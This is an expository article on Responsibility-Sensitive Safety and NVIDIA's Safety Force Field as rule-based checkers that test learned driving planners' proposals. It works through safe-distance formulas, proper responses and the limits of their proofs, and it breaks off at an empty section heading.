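# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field as checkers on learned driving planners

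## Why a learned planner is given a rule-based checker

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the Safety Force Field (SFF) are mathematical models of safe driving. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published RSS in 2017, and the chip company NVIDIA published SFF in March 2019. Each is a set of explicit rules about distance, speed and braking. An automated vehicle's onboard computer can use these rules to work out whether an action leaves the vehicle able to avoid a collision it would be responsible for. Separate software chooses the route and lane, and in recent designs this software is often a neural network. Nobody can prove in advance that the network's choices are safe, but engineers can use the rules to check each choice before the steering and brakes carry it out.

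### What a learned planner computes

The planner is the part of the software that chooses how the vehicle will move over the next few seconds. Engineers call the vehicle it controls the ego vehicle, to tell it apart from other traffic. A learned planner is a neural network trained for this job, mostly on recorded driving. It outputs either a trajectory (a series of future positions) or a direct command to the steering, throttle and brakes.

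NVIDIA describes a recent example in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The network takes in images from several cameras, the ego vehicle's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) gives the motion history for Alpamayo 1, a planner of the same family, as 16 poses over the past 1.6 seconds. From its inputs, Alpamayo-R1 generates a short written chain of reasoning and 64 future points, each with a position and a heading, at ten per second, which covers 6.4 seconds of driving. In road tests the computation took 99 milliseconds.

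Older designs divide driving between a perception module that detects cars, people and lanes, a prediction module that estimates where the cars and people will go, a planning module that picks a path, and a control module that turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers decide what passes from one module to the next, and they can test each module alone. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness of this design to the connections between modules. A better detection score may do little to improve planning, and the planner works from a summary that leaves out information the cameras captured. An end-to-end network removes the hand-designed connections because its developers train the whole system on the final driving task. It can still contain recognisable parts, such as an internal map or a list of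 objects.

Agarwal (2026) writes in *Compound AI* that modular systems are easier to validate but adapt poorly to new places, while end-to-end systems adapt well but are hard to inspect. Agarwal directs onboard autonomy at General Motors and is arguing for the company's own hybrid, but the comparison is a common one. Marco Pavone of NVIDIA likewise says that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification".

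Splitting a driving system into modules does not make it provably safe. Tests of a detector can measure how often it misses a cyclist in a test set, but they don't prove that the path computed from a correct list of objects is safe. Nobody can prove that a planner respects a rule until someone has stated the rule precisely, and RSS and SFF try to supply such rules for driving decisions.

Size is a further obstacle for end-to-end networks. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) computed guaranteed limits on how far a network's steering can drift in fog, darkness or low sun, covering every strength of the disturbance between a clear image and a degraded one. Their four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, controlled only the steering, and drove at a constant 20 mph in a simulator. The team had to train small networks for the purpose because larger ones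 require more computation to check. By comparison, NVIDIA trained versions of Alpamayo-R1 with up to 7 billion parameters, which are not the same as neurons, but the difference in size is still large. Guan and colleagues note that most published work on end-to-end driving offers better benchmark results instead of guarantees.

A planner can score well on benchmarks and still fail to react to a pedestrian in its path. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into camera images of real driving scenes, on the path the vehicle had driven and between half a second and two seconds ahead. It changed nothing else except the object's shadow, so any change in the planned trajectory came from the object. For four of the six planners tested, adding a pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by about two percentage points at best. The two Alpamayo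 planners did better, but even in their best case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of their plans were unsafe. Often the written reasoning mentioned the pedestrian but the trajectory continued regardless.

Some of those collisions were unavoidable, since a car travelling at 40 km/h cannot stop in half a second. But at that speed a car covers 22 metres in two seconds, and braking at 8 m/s² stops it in under eight metres. Excluding the unavoidable collisions barely changed the reported improvements. The test is limited because it scores a single four-second plan and never lets the vehicle drive on and plan again. A short round of extra training taught one of the planners to brake hard, including for objects that were not in its training data, so the fault is at least partly fixable once someone knows to look for it.

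### One planning cycle with a checker

A checker is a separate component that tests each output of the planner against fixed rules. It is part of a loop that runs several times a second. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a motorway and a faster car is coming up behind it in the left lane.

1. The learned planner outputs a trajectory that moves the ego vehicle into the left lane. This output is the proposal for the cycle.
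2. The checker combines the proposal with the measured positions and speeds of the surrounding road users, and computes whether the move leaves enough room for the faster car to slow down.
3. If there is room, the proposal goes unchanged to the controller that operates the steering and brakes.
4. If there isn't, the checker has two options. In a veto it rejects the proposal, and the vehicle uses another proposal or a fixed response such as braking in its lane. In a correction it replaces the proposal with a permitted action, usually one close to it, such as holding the present lane and speed.
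5. New sensor data arrive and the next cycle begins.

The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) vetoes trajectories that fail a test. When its planner's ordinary proposals fail, the system looks for a recovery trajectory, which must also pass. If nothing passes, the vehicle brakes cautiously as a last resort, without the assurance of a tested trajectory. NVIDIA designed SFF to correct a planner's choices as well as veto them. According to Ng in NVIDIA's engineering series *DRIVE Labs*, SFF selects the combination of braking and steering that departs least from the planner's choice while being at least as safe as a standard stopping manoeuvre.

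The usefulness of a checker's veto depends on what replaces the rejected proposal. In one case from *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), a learned planner headed into the oncoming lane, and the only command its rule-based guard permitted was to stop. The car stopped, and the run ended in a timeout instead of a crash. A checker with very cautious rules also leaves the car standing at junctions, while one with very lax rules provides little protection.

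Like any checker, the guard in that work also acted only on the output of its perception system. Rules about gaps between vehicles require a list of vehicles, which an end-to-end network may never produce. A second perception system can supply the list. NVIDIA, for instance, pairs its end-to-end software with a separate safety-certified perception and planning stack.

### Functional and nominal safety

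Car makers have a mature discipline for making electronics safe, but it doesn't cover a bad lane change. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, distinguishes functional safety from nominal safety. Functional safety concerns hardware faults and software bugs, such as a memory error that corrupts a speed reading or a braking signal that never arrives. The standard ISO 26262 deals with these. Nominal safety concerns the decisions of a system in which every part works as built. A vehicle can meet every functional safety requirement and still pull out in front of a lorry because the logic that chose the manoeuvre was bad.

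The failures in ReactBench-AD are nominal, because the planned path ran through a pedestrian even though no chip failed and no program crashed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. But Ghalan and colleagues point out that these standards all require engineers to be able to list the ways a component might fail, and the best-performing end-to-end networks are the least suited to such a list. RSS and SFF address nominal safety, but they depend on functional safety, since a correct rule is of little use if the computer miscalculates it.

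### The argument from mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no one could drive a planner long enough to establish its safety by counting accidents. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving (10⁻⁶ per hour). They assume society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means 10⁻⁹ per hour, a target they take from airbags and aviation. Observing a rate that low takes on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 mph.

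Even 30 billion miles of driving is too little to show that a planner meets the target. If the true probability of a fatal accident in one hour is p, the chance of driving 1/p hours without one is (1 − p)^(1/p). The RSS paper proves that this is at least e⁻², or about 14%, and for rare events the exact value is close to e⁻¹, or 37%. A planner that just misses the target therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of driving all 30 billion miles without a fatal accident. Reducing that chance to 5% would take three times the distance.

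According to the paper, changing even one line of the planner's code could introduce an undetected failure, so test driving must start again from zero. Retraining a neural network can change millions of weights at once.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator which correctly predicts one planner's accident rate may fail to do so for the next. Their example is a new planner that, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, makes an odd move that confuses human drivers. If the old planner never made that move, nobody had a reason to model how people react to it. Lists of test scenarios have a related weakness, because developers can tune a planner to pass them.

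The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on three assumptions. The lemma treats hours of driving as independent samples from the same conditions, but conditions differ between empty roads and city centres, and the paper itself describes some miles as "low value". The lemma also counts only fatal accidents as evidence and takes the thousandfold improvement as given. This last assumption matters a great deal, because the paper's own figure for parity with human drivers is 30 million miles. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million fully autonomous miles through March 2026, and by the end of June it had passed 270 million, nine times the parity figure. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure its injury rate in a realistic time.

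Counting miles has been more informative than the 2017 paper suggests for judging whether a fleet beats human drivers. It is still impractical for verifying the target of 10⁻⁹, because at the pace of that last quarter Waymo would need about 150 years to reach 30 billion miles. More frequent events are an imperfect substitute, since the paper questions whether near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter here. The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that the count must restart with each new version of the planner. A new version shares a great deal with the old one, so evidence about the old one seems to have some bearing on the new one. It is hard to say how much, though, and with a neural network nobody can tell by inspecting the change.

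None of this shows that fixed rules reach 10⁻⁹ either. But if a checker enforces a proven rule, the result holds for any planner, so it doesn't have to be re-established by driving when the planner is retrained or replaced. The proof relies on assumptions about how hard other cars brake and what the sensors detect, and someone still has to find out how often those assumptions fail.

### The car with nowhere to go

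No checker can guarantee that the ego vehicle will never be in a collision. When the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with one car ahead, one behind and one on each side, no steering, braking or acceleration can get it out if the others close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time, and no action in this position meets that definition. The ego vehicle would have to stay parked to be sure of avoiding the position, because it will arise sooner or later on any highway with more than two lanes.

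Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* with a single lane, where the car in front brakes while the car behind accelerates. They also consider a weaker requirement, that the ego vehicle at least come to a stop before anything hits it. This fails too, because no car could guarantee it while travelling at speed in dense traffic.

Both companies therefore promise something weaker. Mobileye aims for the ego vehicle never to cause an accident and to leave room for the reasonable mistakes of others. NVIDIA aims for the ego vehicle never to contribute to an unsafe situation. Each company also proves that there are no collisions if every road user follows the rules and the model's other assumptions hold. On real roads many drivers will break the rules, and passengers can still be hurt in crashes that other drivers cause. But a car can keep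 the weaker promise and still make progress on the road.

### The two models in outline

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which governs compensation for harm. This duty obliges people to act with reasonable care where they could injure others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express one reading of it mathematically, starting from five maxims: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. As an example of the last maxim, Mobileye says that if an object suddenly appears in the road, the car should swerve into the next lane if that lane is clear, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings. For each pair of vehicles, RSS defines a safe distance and limits what each may do once the gap is too small. RSS can serve as a checker because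 these rules don't depend on how the planner works.

NVIDIA (2019) announced SFF on 18 March as part of its driving software. Its core principle is that every road user should carry out a safety procedure, such as braking while following the lane, or do something at least as good, before it is too late. The software calculates the space each road user would sweep through while stopping, and restricts the ego vehicle's actions when two of these regions are about to overlap. A separate layer handles traffic law and right of way. Nistér and colleagues hold that a collision risk exists no matter who is right.

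About a week after NVIDIA announced SFF, Mobileye published *Innovation Requires Originality*, which treated SFF as an imitation of RSS and said that NVIDIA had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety and then withdrawn. NVIDIA's introduction to SFF, however, refers readers to an NVIDIA document dated 2017 for the precise mathematics. The two models are clearly similar. Both recognize that a boxed-in car cannot avoid every collision, so they guarantee only that the car will not cause one. Their calculations differ, since RSS measures gaps along the lane and across it separately, while SFF tests for overlap in space and time together.

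## Safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker can use the current gaps along and across the lane to judge whether a collision could happen later. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) requires every RSS safety condition to be instantly checkable, meaning that it refers only to current quantities such as positions and speeds. When one car follows another, the gap must exceed the safe distance, which is the smallest gap that prevents a collision under the assumed worst behaviour of both vehicles.

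### Two cars driving the same way

On a straight road with a single lane, the worst case that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for begins when the front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car takes some time to react, and during that time it may even be speeding up. Then it brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front, until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars never touch during this sequence. Four parameters describe it:

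- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- *a* is the maximum acceleration of the rear car during that delay.
- *b* is the minimum braking, the deceleration that the rear car must reach at least once it responds.
- *B* is the maximum braking, the hardest deceleration that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

"Minimum braking" means that the calculation relies on the rear car braking at least as hard as *b*, though it may brake harder. Hasuo describes the same quantity as the maximum comfortable braking rate, because the rear car should be able to stop without emergency braking.

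If the rear car is travelling at speed v₁, it covers v₁ρ during the response time, plus ½aρ² if it accelerates throughout. Its speed is then v₁ + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at *b* from a speed v needs v/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it travels v²/(2b). The rear car's braking distance is therefore (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b). Meanwhile the front car, which started at v₂, rolls forward v₂²/(2B) before it stops. The rear car can use that stretch of road too, so it comes off the total:

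d = max{0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)}

The distance runs from the front bumper of the rear car to the rear bumper of the front car.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS program, describes the two braking values as a rule of thumb from German driving schools and offers them only as suggestions.

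| Part of the calculation | Term | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time, at its present speed | v₁ρ | 15.00 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½aρ² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car braking from 31 m/s | (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) | 120.13 m |
| Front car braking from 30 m/s, subtracted | v₂²/(2B) | −56.25 m |
| Safe distance | d | 79.1 m |

About 64 m of the 79.1 m is the extra distance the rear car needs, compared with the front car, to brake to a stop. Acceleration during the response time adds only 0.25 m to the distance travelled in that time, but it also raises the speed from which the rear car brakes by 1 m/s, which adds 7.6 m to its braking distance.

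Britain's Highway Code (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*) calls for a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 60 m at 30 m/s. The RSS distance corresponds to 2.6 seconds, within the "2 to 3 seconds" that Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) gives as the usual advice to new drivers. Under the same Highway Code rule, drivers should never get closer than their overall stopping distance, which would be 135.4 m for the rear car in this example. RSS permits a shorter gap because it assumes the front car needs at least 56 m to stop.

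If the front car runs into something, it will stop in a shorter distance than the formula assumes, and a rear car at exactly the safe distance is not guaranteed to avoid a collision. Hasuo's example of an event outside the model is a comet striking the front car, for which nobody would blame the driver behind. Hitting a stationary lorry has much the same effect and is much more common.

### Why the stopping points are enough

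The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This isn't obviously enough, because the cars might touch earlier, while both are still moving.

The proof in the Mobileye paper rules this out by comparing the two cars' speeds over time. If the rear car starts faster, the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. If it starts slower, the gap grows at first. If the speeds later become equal, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start, when the cars are apart, or at the end, which the formula covers.

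This argument requires the rear car's minimum braking to be weaker than the front car's maximum braking. Suppose instead that a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, while a front car at 20 m/s brakes at only 4 m/s². Their stopping distances are 56.25 m and 50 m, a difference of 6.25 m. A gap of that size is too small, because the rear car gains 12.5 m on the front car in the 2.5 seconds before their speeds become equal, and it would hit the front car while both were moving.

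The zero in the formula covers the case where the front car is pulling away. With the base-case parameters, a car at 10 m/s behind one at 30 m/s gives −35.9 m. A negative gap has no meaning here, so the safe distance is zero and any gap is enough.

RSS allows for the front car braking at any moment, whereas time to collision, the measure that many automatic emergency braking systems use, assumes that both cars will keep their current speeds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so it is infinite whenever both cars travel at the same speed, however close they are. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes a car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. A system that reacts two seconds before a predicted collision would not act until the gap had fallen to 2 cm. With the braking and response values of the base case, the RSS distance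 for these two cars is 14.1 m.

The formula simplifies braking by assuming that the rear car reaches its full deceleration of 4 m/s² the instant the response time ends, whereas in a smooth stop the deceleration builds up gradually. *Vision Zero* generalises the definition to any braking profile, meaning any planned course of speed over time that ends in a stop. One of its profiles limits how quickly the deceleration may increase. A gap is still safe if both cars would stop without colliding when each follows its profile.

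### Oncoming cars

The terms "rear" and "front" have no meaning when two cars are heading towards each other. This happens on narrow two-way roads, during overtaking, and when a stationary car suddenly reverses towards a parking space. In the last case, the car behind may hit the back of the reversing car without being at fault.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore expect both cars to brake. They call a car's speed positive if it is travelling in the permitted direction of the lane and negative if it is not. Let car 1 be on its correct side and car 2 on the wrong side. In the worst case both accelerate towards each other during the response time, reaching speeds u₁ = v₁ + aρ and u₂ = |v₂| + aρ, and then brake to a stop:

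d = ½(v₁ + u₁)ρ + u₁²/(2c) + ½(|v₂| + u₂)ρ + u₂²/(2b)

Here *c* is a separate minimum braking value for the car on its correct side. The formula adds the two cars' stopping distances, because both cars use up the road between them. With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, *c* set to 3 m/s² (Intel's suggestion) and the other values as in the base case, the safe distance is 310.8 m, almost four times the safe following distance.

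The car on the wrong side has to brake harder, at 4 m/s² in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by common sense, arguing that this car created the conflict by being in a lane meant for oncoming traffic, so its driver has more of the duty to resolve it. The other car only has to brake gently, which lengthens the safe distance. If both had to brake at 4 m/s², 270.8 m would be enough. An ego vehicle that crosses into the oncoming lane to overtake therefore needs an extra 40 m of clear road.

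Strauss and Mitsch (2023) treat the two cases separately in *Slow Down, Move Over*, which expresses RSS in a form that proof-checking software can verify. They assume that a car must stop completely and change gear before it can pass from one case to the other. This fits the reversing car, which must stop between moving forward and moving backward.

### Gaps to the side

Cars in neighbouring lanes also need a safe distance between their sides. Neither car is the leader in the sideways direction, so both are assumed to behave the same way in the worst case. They accelerate towards each other during the response time, then brake sideways until they have no sideways speed. The safe distance must be large enough to leave a margin μ between them after this.

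Let car 1 be on the left and car 2 on the right, and count sideways speeds as positive towards the right. With *a* and *b* now standing for the sideways limits, the speeds after the response time are u₁ = v₁ + aρ and u₂ = v₂ − aρ, and the safe distance is

d = μ + max{0, ½(v₁ + u₁)ρ + u₁²/(2b) − [½(v₂ + u₂)ρ − u₂²/(2b)]}

The margin μ is needed because a moving car always drifts a little to either side, whereas a stationary car can keep its forward speed at exactly zero. Without the margin, two cars could end the manoeuvre with their sides touching, and the slightest drift would then cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also use μ to treat a car's sideways speed as zero if the car drifts a few centimetres and returns to its earlier position without leaving a band of width μ.

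Suppose that car 1 drifts to the right at 0.5 m/s while its neighbour holds its lane. The response time is again 0.5 s, sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s², sideways braking is at least 0.8 m/s², and μ is 0.1 m. During the response time, the drifting car speeds up to 0.6 m/s and moves 0.275 m. It needs another 0.225 m to stop drifting, which makes 0.5 m in all. The neighbour might also start to move sideways, which adds 0.03 m. With the margin μ, the safe distance is 0.63 m. If neither car were drifting, 0.16 m would be enough.

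Intel suggested these sideways limits, which are far below what a car can physically do, so that cars in adjacent lanes could pass each other. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has 0.5 m to spare on each side. If a human driver takes two seconds to respond, accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s² uses 0.4 m of that and braking at 0.8 m/s² uses the remaining 0.1 m. With a higher acceleration limit, two cars would count as too close even if each drove straight down the middle of its lane.

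The printed formula is more cautious than the definition behind it when a car is moving away from its neighbour. If car 2 is still moving to the right after the response time, it moves further right as it brakes, which widens the gap. The formula gives that movement the opposite sign, so the required distance is larger than necessary. This error could cause a checker to flag two cars drifting in the same direction at the same speed.

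### Turning a curved road into a straight one

All three formulas are for straight lanes of constant width. To apply them to real roads, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe each car's position with two numbers. The longitudinal position is the distance along the lane's centre line. The lateral position is the offset from the centre line as a fraction of the lane's width at that point, from −½ at the left edge to +½ at the right edge. Speeds and accelerations are calculated from how these two numbers change over time.

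In these coordinates, a car that follows a bend has no lateral speed or acceleration, although its tyres are pushing it round the curve. A car ahead along the lane always has the larger longitudinal position, even in a hairpin where it is pointing back the way it came. Because lateral position is a fraction of the lane's width, a car that follows the edge of a widening lane stays at ½ and doesn't count as moving sideways, even though it moves away from the centre line. Each point in the lane has only one pair of coordinates as long as the lane is no wider than half the radius of the bend, which the paper expects to hold on every practical road.

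The formulas need fixed limits on acceleration, but the conversion distorts distances. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, which explains how the open-source program handles this problem, gives examples. A sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² is a quarter of a lane width per second squared in a 4 m lane and half a lane width per second squared in a 2 m lane. On a 180° bend with an inner radius of 50 m, the inner edge of a 4 m lane is 157 m long and the outer edge is about 170 m, so the same speed in metres per second converts to different longitudinal speeds at the two edges.

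Intel's program builds a separate coordinate system for each pair of vehicles. It merges the lanes around them into a single stretch of road, measured in metres, and uses the greatest and smallest widths and lengths in that stretch. This has the same effect as drawing a larger outline around each vehicle. The constant-acceleration formulas remain valid, but the check is more cautious on bends and where lanes change width.

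Vehicles at junctions and roundabouts don't share a lane. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) point out in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* that projecting other vehicles onto the ego vehicle's lane is not enough there. The checker has to consider each vehicle's path and the point where it crosses the ego vehicle's lane.

### When both gaps are too small

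RSS classes a situation as dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral gaps are both below their safe distances. Two cars can collide only if both gaps close, so one safe gap is enough to keep them apart.

If the lack of either a longitudinal or a lateral gap were dangerous by itself, ordinary traffic would be impossible. Cars travelling side by side on a motorway have no longitudinal gap, and a car directly behind another has no lateral gap, so nobody could overtake or drive in a queue. Under the RSS definition, the situation becomes dangerous when cars travelling side by side drift too close together, or when the rear car in a lane gets too close to the one in front. The definition covers vehicles of any shape, including articulated lorries and cars with an open door, because the calculation uses the worst case over all points of each vehicle.

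In the lane change from the previous section, the ego vehicle was about to move left while a faster car was approaching in the left lane. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the other car is 100 m behind at 36 m/s. This longitudinal gap is already too small, because the safe distance with the base case parameters is 133.1 m. The situation is still safe while the ego vehicle stays in its lane, where the lateral gap between the line of its left side and the line of the other car's right side is perhaps 1.5 m. If the ego vehicle moves left at 0.5 m/s, the situation becomes dangerous once the lateral gap falls below 0.63 m. RSS then requires it to stop moving sideways, because the lateral gap was the last to become too small.

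## The proper response and what its proof covers

A safe distance prevents a collision only if the vehicle acts when the gap falls below it. RSS calls the required action the proper response, a set of limits on acceleration that the vehicle must obey while the situation is dangerous. The limits leave the planner some freedom. For example, it can propose braking harder than the required minimum.

### The limits

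For two cars travelling the same way, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a proper response that begins when the situation becomes dangerous. During the response time ρ, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car may not brake harder than *B*.

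After the response time, two oncoming cars must both brake to a full stop, the one on the wrong side at *b* or harder and the other at *c* or harder.

Both cars again have the same duties in the sideways direction. During the response time, neither may exceed the sideways acceleration limit. Each must then brake sideways at the minimum rate or harder until its sideways speed is zero. After that, it may hold its line or move away from the other car, but not move closer. A real car cannot switch instantly from sideways braking to a straight course, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept any manoeuvre that covers no more sideways distance than steady braking at the minimum rate. For example, a car can brake harder at first and then straighten up gradually.

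When both gaps are too small, the response depends on which one became unsafe last. Cars that drift toward each other while side by side must therefore stop drifting, and a car that gets too close to the one in front must brake. In the earlier lane change, the ego vehicle must stop moving left, but the faster car behind does not have to slow down.

This rule also makes the proof possible. A response is sure to work only if it starts with the full safe distance available, and the gap that became unsafe last is the one that was still safe a moment earlier.

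### A timeline for two cars

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 85 m apart, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². As in the base case, the response time is 0.5 s, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the minimum braking is 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed until the situation becomes dangerous. The last two columns compare a rear car that then accelerates throughout the response time with one that continues to hold its speed.

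| Time | Event | Speed of front car | Gap if rear car accelerates | Gap if rear car holds its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Front car starts to brake | 30.0 m/s | 85.0 m | 85.0 m |
| 0.2 s | Situation becomes dangerous | 28.4 m/s | 84.8 m | 84.8 m |
| 0.7 s | Response time ends and rear car starts to brake | 24.4 m/s | 82.8 m | 83.1 m |
| 3.75 s | Front car stops | 0 | 44.1 m | 47.4 m |
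| 8.2 s | Rear car stops if it held its speed | 0 | 0.1 m | 7.9 m |
| 8.4 s | Rear car stops if it accelerated | 0 | 0.0 m | 7.9 m |

The gap shrinks by only 15 cm before the situation becomes dangerous, while the safe distance grows from 79.1 m to 84.8 m because the front car needs less road to stop as it slows. The response time starts when the gap becomes too small rather than when the front car's brake lights come on, so the 5.9 m that the rear car initially had beyond the safe distance gives it an extra 0.2 s.

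A rear car that accelerates as much and brakes as little as the limits allow stops with no gap left, as the definition of the safe distance implies. A rear car that holds its speed during the response time doesn't have to brake at 4 m/s² all the way to a stop. Once it has slowed to 10 m/s, at about 5.7 s, it is 20.4 m from the stationary front car, which is the safe distance at that speed. It may then release the brakes. If it rolls on at 10 m/s, the gap immediately becomes too small again and a new response time begins. Even if it accelerates within the limits for that half second, it can still stop in 20.4 m.

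### The proof by induction

The timeline covers one episode of braking, but a car may brake thousands of times, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction. They show that the first stretch of driving is free of collisions and ends in a safe situation, and that every such stretch is followed by another. The argument for a single lane in which nobody reverses is as follows.

1. Before the rear car first sets off, it has hit nobody. A stationary car may not set off in a dangerous situation, so the situation is safe when it starts.
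2. Take any later moment at which the situation is safe. If it never becomes dangerous again, there is no collision, because the gap has to be too small before the cars can touch.
3. If it does become dangerous, the rear car begins its proper response. This stretch ends when the gap is safe again or when the rear car has stopped, whichever happens first.
4. The cars cannot touch during the stretch, because the safe distance allows for the worst that both may do in it.
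5. If the stretch ended with a safe gap, the argument returns to step 2. If it ended with the rear car stationary, the rear car waits until the gap is safe before it sets off, and the argument returns to step 2 from there.

This proof requires only the rear car to follow the proper response. The front car can do anything except reverse or brake harder than *B*. A checker that enforces the response on the ego vehicle is therefore enough to prevent it from running into the car ahead.

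On a road with several lanes, the proof has the same structure, except that a dangerous stretch can also end when the two cars are no longer getting closer in one of the two directions. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the lateral safe distance relies on both cars to stop drifting, so the proof assumes that every car complies. The result, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia", is that nobody collides if everyone on the road responds properly.

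### Why one pair at a time is enough

The proof deals with two cars, but the ego vehicle may have twenty around it, so the checker works out the proper response to each one separately and then applies the strictest limit. Suppose that a lorry and a motorcycle are side by side in the lane ahead. The gap to the lorry has been too small for more than half a second, so the ego vehicle's acceleration may be at most −4 m/s². The gap to the motorcycle has only just become too small, so the limit for the motorcycle alone would still allow the ego vehicle to accelerate at 2 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both limits. The calculation grows in proportion to the number of road users, whereas considering every combination of their movements would soon become too slow.

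This works only because the limits never contradict each other, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions with this in mind. They consider an additional rule that would require a front car to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. Under that rule, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. Under the actual rules, the middle car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder for the car in front and at no more than 8 m/s² for the car behind, so any rate between the two satisfies both. If cars drift towards the ego vehicle from both sides, it must not move towards either, so it can comply by holding its line.

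The method leaves out collisions between two other vehicles. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, give the example of a car that brakes repeatedly. The car behind has to do the same, and a third car runs into it. In another example, a car suddenly crosses two lanes and startles a nearby driver, who swerves into another vehicle. Under RSS, the first car is not at fault in either case.

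Shea-Blymyer and Abbas support this objection with a formal argument in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In their system, an agent that refrains from refraining from an act does the act. They read RSS as permitting a car to refrain from refraining from helping to cause a crash between others, and conclude that RSS permits the car to help cause it. Their examples are more persuasive than this argument, because by their definition an agent brings something about only if its choice guarantees the result, and repeated braking doesn't guarantee that a third driver is following too closely. If the other drivers obeyed RSS, the braking would cause no crash. But many don't, and a checker that tests only pairs including the ego vehicle will accept a proposal that sets off a pile-up behind that vehicle.

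### What breaks the proof

The most obvious case the proof does not cover is a front car that brakes harder than *B*. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² in the timeline above, it stops after 45 m instead of 56 m. A rear car that accelerates during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s² hits it at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). The ego vehicle cannot know how good the other car's brakes are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could have assumed that any car may stop instantly, but the ego vehicle would then have to treat every car ahead as a stationary object, and traffic would not flow.

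The proof also assumes that the cars start a safe distance apart. Suppose that the checker takes control with the cars 60 m apart at 30 m/s, which is the two-second gap of the Highway Code. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at that moment, a rear car doing the least that the limits allow hits it at about 12 m/s. A change in the road surface can also make the distance unsafe, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for wet or icy roads. If both braking values halve, the safe distance at 30 m/s rises from 79.1 m to 143 m, and a car following at the old safe distance is much too close.

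The proofs do not fully cover reversing. The single-lane proof excludes it, because otherwise a car that rolled backwards down a hill into the one behind would count as the victim. The full model treats a reversing car as oncoming traffic, so the safe distance jumps when a stationary car begins to reverse. For a car approaching at 10 m/s, it rises from 20.4 m to 25.8 m, using the 3 m/s² braking rate that Intel suggests for a car on its correct side. A gap of 22 m is therefore safe at one moment and almost 4 m too short at the next. The approaching car now only has to brake at 3 m/s², which takes 25.4 m to stop it, so it could hit the reversing car even though both had kept to their limits. The proof for several lanes does not address this jump. A fix seems easy, for example requiring the approaching car to brake at 4 m/s² and keep a longer distance from stationary cars that might reverse,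 but it would be an addition to the published rules.

Finally, other drivers may not comply. In the earlier example of a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s, the situation became dangerous at a lateral gap of 0.63 m. If the drifting driver never corrects, the cars touch 1.3 seconds later. The limits described so far only require the ego vehicle not to move towards the drifting car, so it would satisfy those limits until the impact.

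### The duty to evade

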